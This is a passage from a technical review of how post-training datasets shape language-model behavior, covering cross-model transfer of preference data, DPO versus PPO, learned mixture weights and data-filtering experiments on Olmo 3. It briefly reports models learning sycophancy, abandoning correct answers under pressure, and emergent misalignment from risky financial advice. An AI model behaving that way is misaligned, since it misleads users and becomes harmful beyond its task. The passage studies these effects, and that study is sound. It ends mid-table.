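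A low score doesn't mean that a source has no effect, either. In the earlier example about answer length, comparing the chosen and rejected answers would give the neutral source a total length score of about zero, yet removing that source would strengthen the model's preference for long answers. Gradients could detect this effect if calculated after training but not before, because the trained model favors long answers and the neutral pairs partly contradict that preference.

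Most attribution scores also have no natural unit. A developer can't tell from a cosine of 0.59 how many more requests the model will refuse if the pair is deleted, or whether its math score will fall. The developer has to retrain the model to find out how large the effect is, what side effects it has, and whether other sources would produce the same behavior anyway.

Scores can still greatly reduce the amount of retraining by narrowing the list of candidate datasets. With 19 SFT datasets, a developer could retrain four times, leaving out each of the three highest-scoring datasets in turn and then, as a control, a low-scoring one of similar size. If removing the control changes the behavior just as much, the scores do not identify the cause.

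## Do the findings hold across base models, sizes and training stages?

Datasets ranked by average score fall in a similar order from one model to the next. The size of a dataset's effect varies more, and a side effect on a particular skill can be large in one model and absent in another. A similar ranking across models therefore doesn't establish that effect sizes or side effects are similar too.

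### Five preference datasets on two base models

The most controlled test for preference data comes from *When Data is the Algorithm*. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on Tülu 3's SFT mixture, then ran DPO on five preference datasets, one at a time, with the same DPO settings for both models. The gains over the SFT models, averaged over 14 benchmarks, were:

| Preference data | Gain on Llama 3.1 8B | Gain on Qwen 2.5 7B | Benchmarks that moved in the same direction on both |
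|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | +3.87 | +3.01 | 14 |
| ORPO | +2.00 | +1.97 | 7 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.30 | +1.84 | 12 |
| HelpSteer | +0.35 | +0.47 | 10 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.07 | +1.56 | 8 |

(ORPO here is a public mixture of about 40,000 pairs that shares its name with a training method.)

The two rankings differ only in the order of the last two datasets, so they agree on nine of the ten possible pairs. Kendall's tau, the proportion of pairs in the same order minus the proportion in the opposite order, is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Two random rankings of five datasets would agree at least this well only 4% of the time. Repeating the training runs could easily change the order, though, because some datasets are nearly tied. HelpSteer and the code pairs are 0.28 points apart on Llama, and ORPO and UltraFeedback are 0.13 apart on Qwen.

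Tülu 3 may also have ranked first simply because it is the largest of the five datasets. Each run made one pass over its data, so the Tülu 3 runs were the longest. Tülu 3 would have the same advantage with any model that benefits from more preference training.

The effects on particular skills are less consistent between the two models. With the code pairs, only eight of the 14 benchmarks moved in the same direction on both models, and chance would produce about seven. The near-zero average on Llama includes large changes in both directions. HumanEval rose by 12.8 points, while ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, fell from 54.95 to 45.05. On Qwen, HumanEval rose by a similar 11.9 points, but ARC-Challenge hardly changed (59.22 to 59.56). UltraFeedback raised Qwen's IFEval score by 7.7 points but lowered Llama's by 0.9.

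### Eight starting models

The study repeated the experiment on six more SFT models, whose developers had used different SFT data. The code pairs had these effects:

| Starting model | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12.8 | −9.9 | −6.5 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +11.9 | +0.3 | −2.7 | +1.6 |
| Apertus 8B | +11.0 | −5.0 | −6.1 | +0.2 |
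| OLMo 2 7B | +9.9 | −2.8 | −1.2 | +1.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +14.9 | −2.6 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Instella 3B | +7.7 | −1.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | +1.2 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +12.7 | +0.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 |

The intended effect carried over well. HumanEval scores rose on every model, and none of the other four datasets raised them as much on any model. The gain was small only on SmolLM2, which solved just two of the 164 problems before DPO and four afterward. Some side effects carried over too, since every model did worse on WinoGrande, a commonsense test about what pronouns refer to. But the loss on ARC-Challenge was twice as large on Llama 3.1 as on any other model, so testing Llama alone would have overstated it.

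Tülu 3's data had the highest average of the five datasets on all eight models, with gains between 1.3 and 4.3 points. At the bottom, the code pairs beat HelpSteer on Qwen and both OLMo models but lost to it on the other five. Second place is uncertain for the six added models because the ORPO and UltraFeedback scores are swapped between the study's summary table and its detailed tables. The discrepancy matters most for SmolLM3, where one of the two datasets raised the average by 2.9 points and the other lowered it by 0.9.

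These six comparisons are also less controlled, because the study used each developer's own DPO settings. It trained OLMo 2 1B with five times Llama's learning rate and a drift penalty a tenth as strong. OLMo 2 1B gained the most from Tülu 3's data, but those settings may explain the gain as much as the model does.

An older experiment also found that some effects were stable across base models and others were not. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback with two models that had the same SFT data, one built on Llama 2 13B and the other on Llama 3 8B. Truthfulness rose by 12.7 points on Llama 2 and 12.2 on Llama 3, and instruction following rose by 8.6 and 7.8. Reasoning rose by 3.1 points on Llama 2 but fell by 2.4 on Llama 3.

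### Instruction data on different base models

Experiments with SFT data support the same conclusion. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, fine-tuned ten base models of about 7 billion parameters on each of ten datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Some patterns were common across models. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction datasets, improved most scores, math datasets improved math scores, and FLAN data lowered most scores. The effects were most similar among models from the same family, while the main pretraining language made little difference.

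Harada and colleagues also found that the similarity between two datasets' effects depended heavily on the model. Two datasets that improved the same benchmarks in one model could affect different ones in another. They describe such pairs as complementary or conflicting, but the comparison uses models trained on one dataset each, so it doesn't measure how datasets interact.

The same data can have opposite effects on models that share a family name. *How code helps different tasks?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided a Python dataset into ten categories by the kind of computation in each solution and trained six chat models on 1,706 examples from each category. On medium-difficulty MATH problems, code for general implementation tasks raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 7.6 points, while dynamic programming (solving a problem by combining the answers to smaller ones) lowered it by 2.9. On Llama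 3.2 3B, implementation code lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by the same amount.

This reversal is one of the most striking among 660 combinations of model, category and test, none of which Yu and colleagues tested for statistical significance. The 10.5-point gap on Llama 3.1 is hard to dismiss as noise, but the changes on Llama 3.2 are small enough to be noise, even averaged over three seeds. The choice of category may have mattered for Llama 3.1 and made little difference for Llama 3.2.

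Training on code data improved question answering more consistently than it improved math and coding. All 60 models that trained on a single category improved their average on five question-answering tests, but only 24 improved their combined average on math and coding.

The value of individual examples may transfer least of all. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), training examples selected using Qwen gave Llama 3.2 3B no detectable advantage over a stratified sample (p = 0.45). When the study kept the proportions derived from Qwen but recalculated each example's value on Llama, the selected examples did have an advantage (p = 0.007). The difference is credible with five runs, but it doesn't rule out that proportions derived from Llama would have been better.

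For learned proportions, *CausalMix* (2026) reports a similar trend when moving to a 7B model, but the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) warns that a mixture that works well for one model may not work for another.

When training involves a second model, the effect of a dataset can depend on that model too. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's predictions on them. The same set of prompts could help with some teacher-student pairs but not others.

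### Why the same data has different effects

A base model's pretraining and mid-training can make a post-training dataset redundant, just as safety dataset A added little once B was present in the earlier example. After SFT on identical data, Qwen 2.5 scored 36.2 on MATH and Llama 3.1 scored 12.1, so most of that difference must come from what the two models learned earlier. Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so outsiders can't check how much of it resembled the post-training problems. Separating the effects of earlier training from those of post-training data requires an experiment that varies both. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) does this by taking four models pretrained with different reasoning data and fine-tuning them on several SFT datasets.

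Harada and colleagues found that SFT data usually helped more when its text was already predictable to the base model. Predictability forecast the gains better than the training data's similarity to the test did. The same dataset can be more predictable to one base model than to another, so its benefit may depend on the model. But the finding is a correlation across a small number of datasets, which also differ in style, subject and answer length.

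The direction of an effect can depend on how good the model already is. The chosen answers in a preference dataset may be better than a weak model's own answers but worse than a strong model's. Anthropic's harmlessness pairs probably made Olmo 3 less safe for this reason.

Ceilings on scores also make effects hard to compare. Suppose a dataset corrects a fraction $f$ of a model's remaining errors. A score of $s$ then rises by

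$$f\,(100 - s)$$

If the data corrects the same share of errors, $f = 0.3$, in two models, the one that scores 60 gains 12 points and the one that scores 90 gains three.

The comparison between Llama and Qwen depends on whether gains are measured in points or as the share of errors removed. Tülu 3's preference data raised MATH by 10.6 points on Llama and 6.9 on Qwen, but it removed similar shares of their errors, about 12% for Llama and 11% for Qwen. The code pairs raised HumanEval by almost the same number of points on both models, which amounted to 30% of Llama's failures and 43% of Qwen's.

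### From 8B to 70B

Ai2 chose different preference mixtures for the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3. The two mixtures share 251,519 pairs, which make up 93% of the 8B mixture and 75% of the 70B mixture. The 8B mixture adds the Persona IF pairs, and the 70B mixture adds 82,783 pairs with WildChat prompts that Ai2 had not used in SFT.

This choice doesn't show that either source works differently at the two sizes. Ai2 ran most of its trials at 8B, including the one in which the unused WildChat prompts lowered the average. Measuring the effect of size would require matching 70B runs with and without those prompts, repeated enough times to average out the much larger noise at that size.

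Even a direct comparison at 70B can depend on the learning rate. Ai2 tested an earlier preference mixture and its eventual 70B mixture at two rates:

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final 70B mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ (used for the 8B model) | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ (used for the 70B model) | 71.2 | 74.4 |

A developer who kept the 8B model's learning rate would have picked the other mixture. This reversal is only suggestive, because the differences could be noise in single 70B runs.

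The larger model's ability may explain two other results. Ai2's best mixture beat UltraFeedback by a wider margin at 70B than at 8B, and Ai2 suggests this is because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70B. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 at 8B but left it at 93.5 at 70B, where there was little room to improve. The 70B run also used a lower learning rate, which may be part of the reason its score didn't rise.

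Accidental habits carried over between sizes more clearly. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Tülu 3 share the same SFT data, and Murray and colleagues tested all three for three habits. The models gave short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, left out any introduction when a prompt contained "Write a Python function", and used a particular solution format for math problems with a character's backstory. The researchers added each habit's trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much the answers changed. All three sizes had clearly learned the habits, and the 8B model showed them most consistently. It therefore makes sense to check a small model for faults that larger models trained on the same data may share.

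### The same preferences under DPO and PPO

A dataset's effect also depends on the training algorithm. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model. Both methods started from Tülu 2 13B and used the same preference pairs, with the larger datasets cut to 60,908 pairs. In each cell, the DPO score comes first and the PPO score second:

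| Preference data | Average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 / 57.3 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 / 55.9 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 / 57.9 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 / 58.7 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 |
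| UltraFeedback | 61.0 / 62.2 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 |

The datasets rank in the same order under DPO and PPO, and PPO's average is 0.7 points higher. The effects of individual datasets on particular skills differ much more. DPO on Nectar lowered coding by 6.1 points, while PPO on the same pairs raised it by half a point, so the coding loss should be attributed to Nectar combined with DPO rather than to Nectar alone.

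Ivison and colleagues report that PPO improved safety by 2.3 points more than DPO on average, but Chatbot Arena accounts for all of that difference. On the other four datasets, PPO's average safety score was slightly lower than DPO's. Training on the Arena votes made the model less safe under both algorithms, but the drop was about twice as large with DPO (24.5 points) as with PPO (12.4 points).

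Part of the gap in reasoning and coding may come from a change in how the models answer. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through math and reasoning problems in writing, even without worked examples in the prompt.

PPO also beat DPO on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, scoring 64.9 to DPO's 64.1. (The accompanying text describes DPO as better, which contradicts these scores.) When Ivison and colleagues mixed math and coding prompts into the PPO training, the average score fell slightly on Llama 2 13B, from 62.8 to 62.4, but much more on Llama 3 8B, from 65.8 to 58.9, with reasoning down by 20 points. A drop that large in one run could be a training failure rather than a typical effect of the prompts.

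For Tülu 3, Ai2 found that PPO did about as well as DPO or slightly worse, though it did little to tune PPO. Its trials also show that settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. An early Tülu 3 SFT model averaged 55.7, and length-normalized DPO on UltraFeedback produced averages from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the learning rate, the strength of the drift penalty and the number of passes over the data. A developer using unsuitable settings could have concluded that UltraFeedback, one of the best public preference datasets, was harmful.

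### Do faults from SFT survive later training?

Faults that a model learns in SFT usually survive DPO and reinforcement learning, but their strength changes. Murray and colleagues tracked three habits through the stages of Tülu 3 8B: the short answers in Malay or Indonesian, the code without an introduction, and a type of math solution that long, elaborate questions triggered. Later training generally didn't remove the habits. It strengthened them in some cases and weakened them in others, and Murray and colleagues found no simple rule that predicted the changes.

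Some of this persistence is easy to explain, because reinforcement learning changes only behavior that appears in the answers it scores. Tülu 3's roughly 30,000 prompts for that stage covered grade-school math, competition math and instructions with explicit constraints, so training on them would not have directly discouraged short answers in Malay.

The survival of invented tool output is more surprising, because it leads to wrong answers on math problems, and the final stage was supposed to discourage those. The format of the training prompts may be responsible, though nobody has tested this. Ai2 placed several worked examples before each math problem, and Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 denied true claims about inventions less often when other exchanges came first, even if those exchanges were themselves denials. If worked examples similarly suppress invented tool output, the model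 would rarely have produced it during reinforcement learning, and training would have had little chance to penalize it.

The persistence results come from tracking a fault through a single series of checkpoints. Murray and colleagues altered the SFT data but did not run the full reinforcement-learning stage, so their experiments don't show how much of a corrected dataset's benefit would remain in the finished model.

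## Can the proportions of a mixture be learned?

Developers often set the proportions of a post-training mixture by hand. For Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues started from a near-uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts, tested removing or adding each kind of prompt, and settled on a hand-made mixture that beat random sampling. Several methods replace this trial and error with optimization. The proportions they learn sometimes beat a mixture's original ones, but equal weights are often about as good. It is usually wrong to read the learned weights as a ranking of the sources by importance.

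Let $w_i$ be the share of the mixture that comes from source $i$, and let $\theta^*(w)$ be the model after training on the mixture. The problem is

$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i = 1$$

Here $L_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss, measured on examples held out of training. A developer can instead maximize an average of benchmark scores. Either way, checking one choice of $w$ takes a full training run.

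Two pretraining methods get around this with small "proxy" models. DoReMi (2023) trains one proxy, gives more weight to the domains where it lags furthest behind a reference model, and uses the average weights to train a larger model. RegMix (2024) trains many proxies on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts the loss from the proportions, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Its main experiment used 512 proxies with a million parameters each, according to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026). *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights fluctuate sharply during training, which the averages can hide.

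The proportions of an SFT mixture are harder to learn this way. A million-parameter model can't follow instructions, so it can't serve as a proxy. SFT budgets are also small enough that a source with a high weight may run out, and the developer must then repeat its examples.

### A formula for the loss

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, predict the validation loss in each domain from the amount of data. If $N_i$ of the mixture's $N$ tokens come from domain $i$, the predicted loss is

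$$L_i \approx C_i\big(N_i + k_i\,(N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

The term with $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ represents transfer. It converts the data from all the other domains into an equivalent number of tokens from domain $i$. The exponent $\beta_i$ sets how quickly the loss falls with more data, $C_i$ sets the scale, and $E_i$ is a floor that no amount of data can get below. The method has four steps:

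1. Train the model on equal samples from each domain (660,000 tokens each in the main example).
2. Change one domain's sample to a third, half, twice or three times its size, keep the others fixed, and retrain. With three domains, this makes 13 runs in total.
3. Fit the five constants for each domain to its five measured losses.
4. Insert the full token budget and find the shares that minimize the sum of the predicted losses. The sum is convex if each $\alpha_i$ is between 0 and 1, so a standard solver can find the minimum.

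Step 3 is the weak point. Five constants can fit five measurements closely even if the formula is wrong. Also, the data from the other domains stays the same in all five runs, so the transfer term is constant and the measurements can't determine $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ separately.

### An example with two domains

Suppose a developer has a budget of 20 million tokens to divide between general instructions and math. For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues report $C = 1.1562$, $\beta = 0.0510$ and $E = 1.0967$ for instructions, and $C = 0.7512$, $\beta = 0.0430$ and $E = 1.4934$ for math. We can ignore their fitted transfer terms here because, at the best split, 7.8 million math tokens are equivalent to only about 860 instruction tokens.

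The minimum is where one more token would reduce both losses equally:

$$C_1\beta_1 N_1^{-\beta_1-1} = C_2\beta_2 N_2^{-\beta_2-1}$$

Solving this gives about 12.2 million instruction tokens and 7.8 million math tokens.

| Instructions / math | Instruction loss | Math loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 1.648 | 1.860 | 3.508 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.605 | 1.869 | 3.474 |
| 61% / 39% (best) | 1.600 | 1.873 | 3.473 |
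| 90% / 10% | 1.590 | 1.896 | 3.486 |

The curve is very flat near the minimum. Any instruction share between 50% and 70% comes within about 0.001 of the lowest loss, so a small error in the fit could change the mixture weights a lot while hardly affecting the model. Increasing the budget from 2 million to 200 million tokens also makes little difference, moving the best instruction share only from 61.5% to 60.7%.

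### Does the formula find good mixtures?

Li and colleagues compared their mixtures of instructions, math and code with a grid search over 21 mixtures, using four models and three budgets. On average, models trained on their mixtures had 0.66% higher perplexity than models trained on the best mixture in the grid. This may not be a demanding test, since in the example above even a 90/10 split raises the total loss by only 0.4%. For three of the four models, the gap grew with the budget, reaching 2.1% for the smallest model, so predictions from small trials may get worse at larger scales.

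They also reweighted six domains of Tülu 3's SFT data. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average of six benchmark scores rose from 61.1 with the original proportions to 63.8 with the learned ones. But giving every domain the same number of tokens scored 63.6, and the 0.2-point difference is far smaller than the spread between seeds in Tülu 3's own 70B runs. With Qwen2.5 32B, weighting the domains equally by examples instead of tokens scored slightly higher than the learned proportions (68.5 against 68.0).

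A lower validation loss doesn't guarantee better benchmark scores. When Li and colleagues reweighted Orca, another instruction collection, the learned weights gave Llama 3.1 70B the lowest perplexity of the four mixtures but a benchmark average of 54.8, compared with 57.2 for the original proportions. They point out that the held-out Orca data differed from the benchmarks.

### Learning the weights by gradient descent

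*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) learns the weights while training a single proxy model. It draws all sources equally and multiplies the loss on source $i$ by $w_i$. The expected training loss is the same as if source $i$ were drawn in proportion to $w_i$, but the weights now appear in the loss, so gradient descent can adjust them.

The method alternates between training the proxy for a few steps and updating the weights. For each update, it calculates how the validation loss after one training step depends on each weight:

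$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \cdot \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_i$ is the training loss on source $i$. A source gains weight if training on it moves the model in a direction that lowers the validation loss. Some attribution methods compare gradients in the same way for individual examples.

For SFT, Tan and colleagues searched for weights for eight domains, including math, code, dialogue and science, using Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct as the proxy and performance on two math tests as the target. They then fine-tuned a 7B Qwen math model with these weights, and it averaged 65.4 on four tests of math, coding and science. The next best method, CLIMB, which also trains many proxies, averaged 59.9.

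The search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 115.9 for RegMix and 117.4 for CLIMB. Nearly all of the reduction comes from training one proxy instead of 64, since RegMix used about 1.8 GPU-hours per proxy. Tan and colleagues did not have enough compute to train the hundreds of proxies that RegMix normally uses, which may have made its mixture worse. The reduction in compute is therefore better established than the 5.5-point lead in scores.

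They also describe problems from industrial use. Proxies with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters gave noisy proportions, with RegMix too. A penalty meant to keep the weights from concentrating on a few sources was not very effective, so they recommend a hard limit, such as using no source at more than three times its original size. Li and colleagues' learned mixture for Tülu 3 would exceed that limit, because it needs about 5 times the original amount of safety data and almost 8 times the precise instruction-following data.

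### Weights that depend on the quality of the data

The best proportions may change when a developer cleans or replaces the data, so proportions learned for one version of a mixture may be wrong for the next. *CausalMix* tests this with 512 runs of Qwen2.5 0.5B, each on a random mixture drawn from a different pool of Tülu 3's SFT data. It then estimates how a larger share of each domain would change the average score, given the pool's difficulty, complexity and writing quality. Larger shares of math, code and safety data lowered the estimated score in low-quality pools but raised it in pools of moderate quality.

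In a 7B model, one version of the method raised the average score over six skills from 60.0 with equal weights to 62.3. Coding rose by 10.8 points and safety by 7.5, while the other four skills fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On benchmarks outside the target, equal weights had the highest average of any method, 49.6 compared with 48.0 for this version. These results come from single runs, but the pattern is what one would expect if the weights were partly fitted to the target's benchmarks.

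### Reweighting preference data during training

Preference mixtures have the same problem, with tasks such as helpfulness, coding and harmlessness competing for influence. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, adjust the weights during DPO. They first train a specialist model on each task's pairs and record its loss on every pair. They then train one general model to match all the specialists:

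$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{L(\theta,z) - L(\theta_i,z),\, 0\}$$

Here $D_i$ is the set of pairs for task $i$, $L$ is the DPO loss, and $\theta_i$ is the specialist. The inner maximum clips the difference at zero, so a pair stops contributing once the general model's loss on it is as low as the specialist's.

After each batch, the method multiplies each task's weight by the exponential of its average clipped difference and rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, if that difference is 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.1 for coding over ten updates, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. One version of AutoMixAlign multiplies the losses by the weights, and the other uses the weights to set how many pairs are drawn from each task.

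Corrado and colleagues tested both versions on Zephyr 7B, a model from 2023, with pairs from Chatbot Arena, CodeUltraFeedback and a safety dataset:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MBPP | HumanEval | ToxiGen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 35.3 | 8.6 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
| DPO on all pairs combined | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| DPO, tasks drawn equally | 47.5 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
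| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 48.4 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 95.9 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 43.6 | 13.0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 |

(MBPP is another set of short Python problems, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.)

The learned weights account for less of this improvement than they appear to in the table. Sampling tasks equally but clipping the loss gave an average of 52.1, and learning the weights without clipping the loss for the model's own updates gave 51.4. Either change alone therefore closes most of the gap between equal sampling (45.0) and the full resampling method (53.2). Both reduce further training on pairs the model has already learned, which may be why their benefits overlap. Training the specialists and then the general model takes about twice the compute of ordinary DPO.

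*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) describes a newer method that lets a developer balance helpfulness and harmlessness with a single setting. Changing this setting moved the scores of Qwen3.5 9B over a range more than five times as wide as that of the most responsive comparable method. But the setting weights two objectives, not two datasets, so it doesn't show which data produced either behavior. *When Data is the Algorithm* instead uses quality labels to select individual pairs within each source.

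### Is a learned weight an attribution?

Tan and colleagues suggest extending FastMix to attribute behavior to data sources. But a mixture weight is a source's best share under a fixed budget, whereas a leave-one-out effect or Shapley value measures how behavior changes when the source is added or removed.

At the best mixture in the two-domain example, one more token from either domain lowers the total loss by the same amount, even though one domain has 61% of the tokens and the other 39%. A large weight means a source stays useful for longer as its share grows. A source the model learns from quickly can have a small weight and a large effect. Tülu 3's instruction-following dataset, for instance, makes up about 3% of the SFT examples but probably accounts for most of a 19-point difference on IFEval.

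Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 70B shows how poorly changes in weight can match changes in skill:

| Domain | Original share | Learned share | Benchmark | Original score | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 57.8% | 12.8% | GSM8K | 86.1 | 80.4 |
| Code | 13.3% | 10.1% | HumanEval | 44.5 | 68.3 |
| Precise instructions | 2.1% | 15.6% | IFEval | 65.3 | 51.2 |
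| Safety | 4.7% | 25.3% | ToxiGen and TruthfulQA | 47.4 | 52.7 |

Coding improved by 24 points although the share of code was smaller, and IFEval fell by 14 points although there was far more instruction-following data. Li and colleagues suspect that repeating the same instruction data caused overfitting. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because equal token weights also required heavy repetition, yet they raised IFEval on Qwen2.5 32B while lowering it on both Llama models. All the shares changed at once, so the table can't show which change caused any particular score.

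A source can get a low weight because it is redundant. An optimizer could give one of two identical safety datasets 20% of the mixture and the other nothing, because any division of their combined share gives the same loss. The opposite can happen when sources complement each other. Mao and Du reanalyzed RegMix's pretraining runs with a model that includes a term for each pair of domains:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i b_i w_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\, w_i w_j$$

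A negative $b_{ij}$ means that two domains together lower the loss more than their separate terms predict. Several domains that looked weak on their own became valuable in combination, especially with web text, so part of each one's weight is due to its partner.

Noise can also lower a source's weight. If the gradients of its examples point in many different directions, they mostly cancel, and the source's average gradient is small. A few of its examples could still cause a distinctive fault, just as about 250 corrections caused Tülu 3 to deny true claims about inventions.

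AutoMixAlign lowers a task's weight once the model has learned it. When Corrado and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena and coding pairs, the weight first shifted toward Chatbot Arena, where the model was further behind the specialist model for that task, and then back toward coding as the gap closed. A high weight therefore marks a task the model has not yet learned well, and the dataset that changed the model fastest could end up with the lowest weight. Tan and colleagues also found that some sources matter early in training and others only later, which a single final weight can't show.

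High weights can also be misleading. For a medical chatbot, Li and colleagues' method produced a mixture of 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical questions. The model trained on this mixture answered 76.8% of medical questions correctly, compared with 76.4% for a model trained only on medical data. The weights do not mean that two-thirds of the model's medical skill came from general instructions. It is also unclear how the method arrived at this mixture, because the published limit on transfer, together with diminishing returns, should allow at most about 240,000 tokens of general data in a budget of 10 million.

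### When the target leaves out a behavior

An optimizer doesn't penalize a behavior that its target leaves out. In Corrado and colleagues' experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback alone raised AlpacaEval 2 from 8.6 to 17.6 but lowered the ToxiGen score from 51.6 to 36.1. If the target had included only helpfulness, the rise in toxicity would not have counted against UltraFeedback.

Sycophancy is especially easy to miss because few standard benchmarks measure it. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3's size-labeled preference pairs raised the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 12% to 35%. Suppose training on these pairs gives a benchmark average of 61, while training on another set gives 60 but leaves that share at 12%. If mixing the two sets simply averages their results, a search for the highest benchmark score will give all the weight to the first set. That weight would reflect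 the one-point benchmark advantage but not the 23-point increase in sycophancy.

A developer could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each percentage point of abandoned answers. The second set would then win if

$$60 - 12\lambda > 61 - 35\lambda$$

which means $\lambda > 1/23$, or about 0.04 benchmark points. The result depends on how much the developer cares about sycophancy, which the data can't determine. It also depends on which form of sycophancy the test measures.

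Even with the right target, changing the proportions may not be enough. A weight can't go below zero, so an optimizer can at most leave a harmful source out. Swapping the labels on the size-labeled pairs made the model less likely to give in than leaving the pairs out did, and no weighting of the original pairs is equivalent to a swap.

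## Does removing or changing the blamed data remove the behavior?

Removing the examples that an attribution method identifies as the cause of a behavior often does not remove the behavior. Refusal is the clearest exception so far, but even then, removing the examples can have side effects.

### Seven behaviors in Olmo 3

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to filter seven behaviors out of Olmo 3 7B. Each attempt required retraining the model, so they used a scaled-down version of its SFT. They started from the mid-trained model and trained a rank-64 LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, on a 1% sample of Olmo 3 Think's SFT mixture. The sample had about 25,000 examples and kept the mixture's original proportions but left out very long examples.

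They chose behaviors that were more common after SFT than before:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers close to the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

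Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 100 questions for each behavior. Rosser and Lee then ranked the training examples with four kinds of attribution: an influence function, a comparison of activations before and after SFT, a probe, and a judge model (Gemini 3 Flash) that read every example. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

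For every behavior except refusal, targeted removal mostly did no better than random removal. The most surprising case is the phrase "your feelings are valid", which the model used as often after the removal as before. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so removing 10% of the data could have eliminated all of them.

When Rosser and Lee removed the examples that the probe had identified as the source of the model's tendency to cite ethical frameworks, the behavior declined. This doesn't show that those examples caused it, because the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviors, so the training run had probably failed to produce a working assistant. In another test, they removed more and more of the examples that the judge had identified as the source of the model's tendency to present both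 sides. The behavior became less common, but removing examples at random reduced it just as much.

Three further tests didn't depend on finding small groups of responsible examples in the full mixture:

- **Training on code alone.** Rosser and Lee trained the mid-trained model only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviors still appeared, although bold text and validating feelings were less common. Refusal did not increase at all.
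- **Adding refusal data back.** They added the 25% of examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal to the coding data. The retrained model refused again, and more than the model trained without the top 10%. This is good evidence that those examples teach refusal.
- **Stripping bold marks.** They deleted the bold marks from the training data, but the share of answers containing bold text did not fall. This measure would miss a change in how much bold text each answer contained.

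The code-only result is the strongest evidence that filtering can't remove most of these behaviors, because the training data excluded all ordinary conversation, so the result doesn't depend on how well any method ranks examples. The comparisons with random removal are less precise because they used only 100 questions per behavior, and they could miss a modest advantage for targeted removal.

### A control with a known cause

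To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of deliberately risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes harmful on unrelated subjects too. They then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples in different ways:

| How they chose the examples to remove | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
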